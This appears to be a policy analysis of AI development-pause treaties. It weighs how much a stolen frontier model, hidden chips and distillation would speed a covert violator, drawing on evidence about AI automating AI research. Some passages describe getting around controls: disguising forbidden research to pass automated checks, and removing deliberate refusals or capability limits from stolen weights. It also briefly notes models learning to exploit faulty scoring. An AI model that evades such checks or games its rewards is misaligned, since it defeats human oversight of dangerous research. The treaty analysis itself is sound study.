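A theft could have much the same effect as a late start. A covert project might begin with a model too weak to do research alone, then steal one that can. In Plan A the permitted models pass that level in the early 2030s, so a project that waited until 2035 to steal one would get an AI as good as the best human experts. The project would still have few chips, but it would have skipped the years of work that would be expected to hold it back in the scenario.

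Plan A relies on preventing the theft of model weights. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards who search everyone for storage devices. In the scenario, the countries become confident in their defences and resume building better models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project calls it "somewhat loadbearing" that the countries can eventually agree on whether weight theft is possible, and says they should stay paused until they agree. It also wants better ways to limit what a rival can learn by training its own model on another model's answers. Plan A's low odds for a covert project are therefore weak evidence about the odds for one that has stolen a top model.

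The theft of a model might do less damage if AI has advanced through more chips rather than better methods. A model that is capable because it is large takes more computing power to run than an equally capable one that relies on better methods, so a thief with a fixed number of chips could run fewer copies.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, who studied with Eth whether AI research could accelerate itself, argues that Plan A makes a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with dry wood. The deal pauses the research that would set off an intelligence explosion, but the chips that would speed up that research keep accumulating in legal data centres. If the deal broke down, the owners could immediately use those chips for the research.

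He takes the authors' estimate to be that ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times faster. With the plan's growth in chips, an explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 than at the start of the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have published methods that regulators later banned as too dangerous, and a violator could use all of them immediately.

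This objection and the case for a slow thief both assume that AI progress depends on computing power. The more it does, the longer a project with hidden chips would take, and the faster a government could move if it seized the declared chips. Someone who trusts Plan A's low estimate for covert projects should therefore take Davidson's warning about open breakout seriously.

Plan A responds by making the declared chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy them, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. A violator could also copy its weights and methods out of its declared data centres before the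 attack, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson argues that if an unrestricted race were 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were only 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the stockpile could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

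Davidson would instead begin by halting the growth in chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less computing power for an open violator to seize, but covert projects would benefit more from leaks. He suggests tighter security and software designed to run badly on any chips except those in legal data centres. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with algorithms because governments could add chips later if that went badly, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be very hard once companies had built them.

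## How well current models do AI research

A deal that begins late leaves less warning, so the danger to an agreement signed soon depends on how good today's models already are at research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. They argued that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP, an American think tank, examined the claim and found some data to support it, but found that how much automation would speed up AI is much less well understood.

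The data cover three things: how well models do on set tasks, how much of a laboratory's work they do, and whether AI as a whole is improving faster. High values for the first two don't guarantee the third. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six for writing and debugging code, two for running experiments, and two for deciding what to test and what the results mean. A model that codes 50 times faster cuts the six weeks to less than a day, but the project still takes just over four weeks, so it is only 2.4 times as fast. If the team chose the wrong experiment and has to repeat everything, the project takes more than eight weeks, and the model has saved less than a fifth of the original ten.

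Today's models can do nearly all the engineering in a research project, and they are far better than people at some tasks scored by a fixed metric. They are much worse at deciding which results to believe and when to start again, so anyone who stole one now would still need some good researchers.

### Tasks with a score

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

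The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers at leading companies have presumably already removed most of the easy waste from the code they use, so a model would find much less to improve there. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training. A real speedup of that size would let the covert project with 1,000 hidden chips finish its three-year training run in about three weeks.

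PostTrainBench more closely resembles the work of building a better model. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and carry out a long task by itself) receives a small open-weight language model and has ten hours on one chip to improve it by further training. Import AI reported the following scores.

| System | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% |
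| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Locus | August 2026 | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | | 51.1% |

Locus, Intology's software for guiding a model through research, raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points without changing its weights, so a thief who took only the weights would start with the lower score. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI and co-founded Anthropic, guesses that AI will pass the human baseline before the end of 2026.

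Locus has already passed it, but only on a version of the test without the ten-hour limit. Locus scored 51.6 per cent there using more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, which a project with 1,000 hidden chips could supply in about four hours. On the same version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 per cent and GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 42.7. For this kind of work, a thief would have gained very little by stealing Opus 4.8 instead of downloading GLM 5.2 for free. The models that the agents improve are tiny by current standards, and the same work on a leading model would take far more computing.

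In both tests, someone else decided what counts as better. Anthropic relaxed this constraint a little in an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

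The result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. A covert project would face the same risk, because it might have to test improvements on small models and could find out whether they were real only by doing an expensive training run.

Models can also complete much longer tasks on their own than they used to. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For software tasks, this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours, which is close to the most that METR's tasks can measure, though a research project can take months.

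### How much of a laboratory's work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, which means it did large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

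To produce the index, Anthropic had its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The models might give too much credit to work like their own. Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is probably too large a change to be only a rating error, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

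Even an accurate figure for the share of work that AI leads wouldn't show how much faster research had become, because AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of software error at Anthropic. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. If staff do the same research as before, and for every 100 of their tasks Claude leads another 35 that they would have left undone, Claude leads 26 per cent of the work even though the original research has not sped up.

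OpenAI made a similar announcement that month, saying that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each human working day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with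 less supervision.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

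Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much more research each person gets done. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. The estimate would be too high if, for example, agents write three lines where a person would have written one. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

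### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is greatly speeding up the laboratories' work, new models should be improving faster too. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and as of August 2026 IFP could see no recent acceleration in those scores. Anthropic applied the same method to a different set of benchmarks, including some of its own, and found that Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend.

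The size of the speed-up depends on where the new trend is taken to start. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reviews Anthropic's estimates. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, annual growth nearly doubles, from 15.5 points to 28.8. With a break at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, it more than quadruples, from 15.7 points to 67.4. An estimate that more than doubles when the break moves by one model is weak evidence of a lasting change. A single jump could also come from a larger training run or one good idea, with little help from AI.

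AI may be contributing to research even though Epoch's trend is steady. Companies may need increasing research effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. The gain could also be too small to see yet. Greenblatt's square-root rule, based on his estimates of what extra labour is worth, gives a rough size for it. If researchers produce four times as much, as Anthropic's staff estimated, methods improve twice as fast and AI progress as a whole is 40 per cent faster. If they produce only twice as much, overall progress is about 17 per cent faster, a change that could easily go unnoticed in a few months of benchmark scores.

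Companies could settle more of these questions by publishing better data. Chan and colleagues note that there is little evidence about the effects of automating AI research, as distinct from how much of it is automated. They suggest that companies track how researchers spend their time and run controlled trials that compare people with AI. For now, the claim that AI has greatly accelerated the whole field rests mainly on one company's measurements of its own models.

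### A test on unpublished research

Most tests of AI research skill use a fixed score, so they can't show whether a model would know what to do without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

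Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, and a computer with full web access. The agent could start other copies of the model to help, and ask one to review its draft. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, on a scale from one to six. The paper on personalities got a two and the paper on tables got a one, both clear rejections.

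The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The team had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on an error they couldn't resolve.

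The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and both reviewers said they resembled the original researchers' early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personalities planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it gave up on building a detector and wrote a paper arguing that none could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

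Over 15 rounds of revision, the copy that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personalities, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

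Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, to check whether their own setup had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent did find a real dataset, but it made most of the same mistakes. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

The test covered only two questions, too few to establish how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. The agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but no human researcher had the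 same six days, so the test doesn't show that a person would have done better.

### Choosing and judging ideas

The agents may succeed at engineering and fail at research for the same reason. Code that doesn't work usually produces an error, so an agent can keep trying until the error goes away, but an agent that drops a good idea after a poor test gets no such signal. Anthropic's agents may have done so well on the problem of weak supervisors because a fixed score showed them at once which of their ideas had worked.

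A covert project could concentrate on research whose results can be scored. Much algorithmic research qualifies, because a training method can be scored by how much computation it needs to reach a given performance. Someone would still have to choose small experiments that predict what happens in a large model, and recognise when a good score is misleading. Opus 4.8 got these kinds of judgement wrong when it relied on small artificial datasets.

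Anthropic thinks that judgement of this kind may matter less than people suppose. It believes that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude now does very well. If that is right, a thief could make a lot of progress in AI research using a model that never produced an original idea. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much leading-edge development depends on open-ended research, so their test doesn't rule this out.

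Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on a problem such as a training run that kept crashing, was about to make a poor choice. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's suggestions were better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

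The models might therefore help a researcher who is about to make a mistake. But the researcher would need to know when to take the model's advice, which would be hard for a covert project with inexperienced staff. Each decision in the test also concerned only the next step. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could correct small mistakes too, but never started again with a new approach.

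Better AI reviewers might eventually close the gap. If a model can reliably tell good research from bad, companies can use its judgments to train other models to do better research. The copies of Opus 4.8 that reviewed the two papers correctly rejected both, but nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

### What the laboratories provide and a thief may lack

The figures for Claude's share of the work and for OpenAI's research intern come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check very little of them. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document OpenAI published on the model's abilities and risks.

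These companies also have far more computing power than a covert project would. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Experienced researchers set the agents' goals and correct them when they go wrong. Even so, Anthropic finds that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff now have many more ideas than they can pursue. A small covert team would have fewer people to check the agents' work and spot the tasks that need a person to step in, which could be half of the longer ones.

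If a country stole a model but not the software that runs it as an agent, the model might not be much help in replacing that software. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the program that ran their agents, using records of earlier trial runs. It made sweeping changes, gave too much weight to a single case, and fixed none of the main problems.

A stolen model could also be better than public tests suggest. Kirgis and colleagues did not run their research questions on Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in leading-edge AI research. Anyone with the weights could try to remove that limit, though success would depend on how Anthropic imposed it. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a thief inside the company's network might take a model that outsiders have never tested.

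## How much research work a thief could get from the stolen model

However good the stolen model is, the amount of work a thief gets from it depends on how many copies its chips can run. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The number of copies that can work at once is

copies = chips running the model × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy.

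If a chip writes 1,000 tokens a second and each copy writes 20, one chip supports 50 copies. A copy here means a separate line of work, and all the copies can share one set of weights. A large model's weights are spread across the memory of several chips, which have to read them again for each new token. One reading can serve many copies, so running more copies adds little time until the text they are working on fills the memory left over from the weights.

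### From chips to copies

Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's V3 model and R1, the version that reasons at length before answering, wrote 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, according to company figures reported in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The models ran on an average of 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial copy of the company's post. Each chip therefore produced about 1,070 tokens a second, enough for 51 copies of the model at 21 tokens a second each.

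A thief who had 1,000 hidden H100s and used half of them to run the stolen model could run about 25,500 copies at DeepSeek's rate. This assumes that the stolen model needs no more computing per token than DeepSeek's did, that the thief runs it as efficiently, and that the chips are never idle. It also assumes that the model reads about 3.6 tokens for each one it writes when doing research, as DeepSeek's did when serving customers.

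That last assumption is probably too generous. An agent working on a large program must keep track of a long history of files, commands and results. AA-AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions whose requests average about 27,000 tokens. NVIDIA reports that on this test an H200, which has the H100's processor but more memory, could run only 1.4 agents at 30 tokens a second each. With 500 such chips, the thief would have 700 agents instead of 25,500 copies.

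The model in that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is also larger than V3. Better tuning might raise the H200's result, because Nvidia's engineers tuned the newer chips while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). One newer chip, the GB300, ran 57.5 agents, 41 times as many as the H200, although it does only a few times as much arithmetic per second. A count in H100 equivalents can therefore greatly understate how many copies of the model a thief with new chips could run.

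### When each copy has to think longer

How much work the copies finish also depends on how many tokens each task takes. A hard problem may take a model ten times as many tokens as an easy one. The table shows how much work 500 chips could do in a day, depending on how many tokens the model needs to match one day of a researcher's work.

| Tokens written per day of human work | Time for one copy at 21 tokens a second | Researchers matched, at DeepSeek's rate | Researchers matched, at the H200's rate |
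|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13 hours | 46,000 | 1,800 |
| 10 million | 5.5 days | 4,600 | 180 |
| 100 million | 55 days | 460 | 18 |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because they assume that every agent writes without a break. Both columns include only work that the model can do. If it can write code but can't choose a good experiment, 46,000 copies of it still can't do the work of a research staff.

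Nobody has established which row is realistic for AI research, but tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some idea of how much text a long task can take. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 still stalled about a third of the way through. However, much of the token total probably came from the model rereading its earlier work, which takes far less computing than writing.

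Longer thinking also delays the answer, and the thief can't always make up for this by running more copies, since some steps have to wait for earlier ones. The thief could make each copy write faster, but then each chip would support far fewer copies. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, raising each user's speed from 30 to 100 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from 116 tokens a second to 26, which means the chip could run only about a fifteenth as many copies.

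### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

The table shows three ways to divide the thief's 1,000 chips between running copies of the model and running experiments, and how much chip time each copy would get per day for experiments. An hour of chip time means one chip working for an hour.

| Chips running the model | Copies at DeepSeek's rate | Chip time for each | Agents at the H200's rate | Chip time for each |
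|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,100 | 4.2 hours | 140 | 154 hours |
| 500 | 25,500 | 28 minutes | 700 | 17 hours |
| 900 | 45,900 | 3 minutes | 1,260 | 1.9 hours |

At DeepSeek's rate, the thief would have little reason to use more than 100 chips to run the model. Those chips would already run 5,100 copies, and any more copies would mostly be waiting to test their ideas. At the H200's rate, 100 chips would run only 140 copies, so deciding how many chips to use this way is harder. Scher thinks that running a model takes relatively few chips, which is true at DeepSeek's rate but much less so at the H200's.

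The thief might also do some of the reasoning for its research in declared data centres, which MIRI's draft treaty allows to keep running existing models. Scher points out that users could disguise forbidden research as permitted work to get it past automated checks. A country with lawful access to a capable model might then be able to keep nearly all its hidden chips for experiments without having to steal a model.

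### What the model could rebuild

The weights file doesn't include the software the thief needs to run the model efficiently. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days as engineers tuned the software for DeepSeek V4. A thief who started at a hundredth of DeepSeek's rate would have about 250 copies running on its 500 chips, instead of 25,500 copies.

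Outsiders can sometimes rebuild such software quickly. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how a team using open-source software matched the performance of DeepSeek's system a little over two months after the day covered by DeepSeek's own figures. On short prompts of 2,000 tokens, the team got about 2,800 tokens a second from each H100. But DeepSeek had published a description of its system. Someone who stole a closed model would have to work out its design from the weights, though they could probably use the model to help.

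Agent software would be easier to replace, since free versions already exist. Artificial Analysis recorded its coding sessions with one of them, OpenCode, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The maker's own version may be better, and good agent software added more than ten points to Opus 5's score on PostTrainBench. The model could also write replacements for much of the maker's internal code. Ordinary mistakes would show up when the program failed to run. But a fault in training code may only make the next model slightly worse, and the thief might not notice until after an expensive training run.

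The thief would also lack training environments, which are collections of automatically scored tasks that a model practises on and learns from. Scher treats the best environments as something to protect separately from the weights. A capable model could write thousands of new ones, but some would have faulty scoring, and a model that practises on those learns to exploit the fault. Finding the faulty ones takes people or more computing.

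### What the model could not write

The record of failed experiments is harder to replace because the maker had to use chips to get those results. Suppose the maker tested 100 changes to its training method and kept ten, and that each test needs 100 chips for a week. With 500 chips for experiments, a thief would need 20 weeks to repeat all the tests. If the thief knew which ten changes had worked, it could check them in two weeks. The model might predict some of the results from published research, but it would still have to test them.

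Spies could get some of this information in other ways. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. An employee who remembers which ten changes worked could save the thief 18 weeks without copying a file.

The thief would also need people who can judge the results. Suppose it has 20 researchers who can each check ten results a day. They could check every result if the model produced 180 a day, but fewer than one in 200 if it produced 46,000, as in the first row of the earlier table. The more work the thief gets from its chips, the more it has to rely on the model's own judgement of that work. Copies of the model can review one another's work, but when Opus 4.8 did this in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it buried the serious faults among minor ones.

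A capable model could replace much of the missing software within weeks or months. It would do less to replace the experimental record and the experienced staff, which are most valuable to a project that has no experiments to waste.

### What the violator could download instead

Without the theft, the violator would still have its own model or the best open-weight one, so the theft adds only the stolen model's advantage over that model.

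In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap grows to six months if the open model must actually score higher. In points, the gap averaged eight on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

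The true gap may be larger, since Epoch can't score models that companies haven't released, and open models tend to do worse on tests that their makers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four.

Cyber tests give similar figures. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, but if the gap is also larger on longer research tasks, short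 tests would understate what a thief gains.

An open model may also be cheaper to run than a stolen one. At advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to the chips each model needs. But if the stolen model needed twice as many chips per copy as an open one, the thief could run only half as many copies, and the theft would be worthwhile only if each copy was much better.

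### Copying a model through its answers

A violator can also narrow the gap by distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for this purpose. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. It also says that these companies use American models as tools in their AI research, so they already get some of the labour that a thief would want.

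Anthropic sells the models being copied and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as the reason its rivals keep up. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation, but the companies' statements don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it. Anthropic claims that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, a treaty that ended distillation would make a stolen model more useful to a violator, because the violator's own models would be further behind.

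Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American evaluation of cyber skills, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained this way may learn little about subjects the original refuses to discuss. A thief with the original's weights could try to remove the refusals and use its abilities in those subjects directly.

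### When a few months make a large difference

A gap of four to eight months could still matter a lot if models become useful for research during that time. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A violator whose model was six months behind in August might still have needed a person to direct almost all of the model's research.

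Small improvements in a model's reliability can greatly increase the share of long projects it finishes. Suppose a project has 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 8 per cent of its projects. At 99 per cent it finishes about 61 per cent. The violator could finish as many projects with the weaker model by running about eight times as many copies, but it would have to sort through about 12 failures for each success, compared with fewer than one for the better model. Each failed attempt might also have used experiment time.

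If both models fall on the same side of that point, the theft adds much less. On the version of PostTrainBench without a time limit, the free GLM 5.2 scored within two points of Opus 4.8. But a single release can make such comparisons out of date. AISI says the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

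### How a long freeze could close the gap

If an agreement stopped the best models from improving, others could catch up with them without stealing anything, possibly with less computing. Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took about an eleventh of that and scored within two points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error. Better methods, distillation or both could explain this.

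Training Kimi K2.5 still took almost six times as many operations as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a new model. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, someone could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 19 months. If the ban on research cut progress to a tenth of that pace, it would take about 16 years. Matching the best models of late 2026 would take longer in either case. But a violator could use hidden chips to exceed the limit, and could spend years collecting answers from a permitted model that no longer changed.

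Stealing the best permitted model would therefore become less valuable as the freeze went on. Once a violator's own model was as good, even perfect security around the original weights would no longer lengthen its breakout time. This would not happen while a plan kept raising the ceiling, as Plan A does in the early 2030s.

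## How much computing power algorithmic discoveries need

If a violator lacks the computing power to reach the forbidden capability with known methods, it must find more efficient ones and test them on its few chips. Researchers discovered many of the methods behind today's models with surprisingly little hardware. But some of the most valuable methods save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so tests on small models may not identify them.

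### The computing behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose methods that the developers had used instead of the most cited ones. For each, he went back to the original paper and added up the operations spent on every model the researchers trained for it. He also recorded the capacity of their chips, because some methods need many chips at once but only briefly.

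About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more than the roughly 10²¹ operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s is half of what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own without declaring it, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A quarter of the innovations took hardly any operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the researchers knew the result would be identical and didn't need to train a whole model to check it.

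The table shows how long some of this work would take a covert project that used 500 of its 1,000 hidden chips for experiments. The times are based on the speed DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That speed is about a third of the one assumed in MIRI's draft.

| Work | Operations | Time on 500 chips |
|---|---|---|
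| The transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 minutes |
| Barnett's halfway point | 10²¹ | 2 hours |
| Chinchilla, on how large to make a model for a given budget (2022) | 10²³ | 8 days |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once (2024) | 4 × 10²³ | 30 days |
| Median innovation in 2028, if the trend continues | 10²⁴ | 11 weeks |

The median is low partly because the list goes back to 2014. Of the eight innovations that Barnett dates to 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10²² operations. The number of operations behind each innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that took hardly any. If that trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would also need around 1,000 H100s, all that the covert project has.

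The discoveries took more computing power than Barnett's count shows, because he could include only published experiments. If a team tried 20 versions of an idea before one worked, and each used as much computing power as the Chinchilla experiments, the 500 chips would need more than five months instead of eight days. His count also leaves out the earlier research that each paper built on and the larger runs that later confirmed the idea. It doesn't cover the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which work at the largest scale.

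However, these researchers had little reason to use fewer chips. With fewer chips, they would probably have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. DeepSeek, which worked under American limits on chip exports, trained V3 with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta spent on its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 performed at least as well. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if the figures are right, 1,000 chips could repeat the training run in about four months.

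Barnett concludes that limits on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as laws.

### Methods that save more in larger runs

Barnett counts each innovation once, regardless of how much computing it saves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the savings in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that a few innovations accounted for most of the savings, and that these innovations saved much more in large training runs than in small ones.

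Their main example is the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. They trained both at a range of small sizes and measured how well each predicted text. More training brings a model's error down towards a floor that it can't get below. The part above the floor shrank in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is the number of operations in training. Because the transformer's error falls faster, its advantage grows with the size of the run. The number of times fewer operations it needs to match an LSTM trained with *C* operations is proportional to

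*C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in *C* therefore nearly doubles the saving. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as many operations as the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and one twenty-ninth as many to reach a lower error. If the same curves hold for larger runs, the saving was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold by 2023.

The other example is the Chinchilla rule. In 2020 researchers recommended using most of any extra computing power to make the model larger, but the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The change matters little in small training runs, but at the scale of 2023 it cut the computing power needed nearly fourfold.

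Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold reduction in computing power between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 12 doublings in efficiency. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule provide more than ten of these doublings, or 88 per cent. For small training runs, all the improvements in the study combined give less than a hundredfold reduction.

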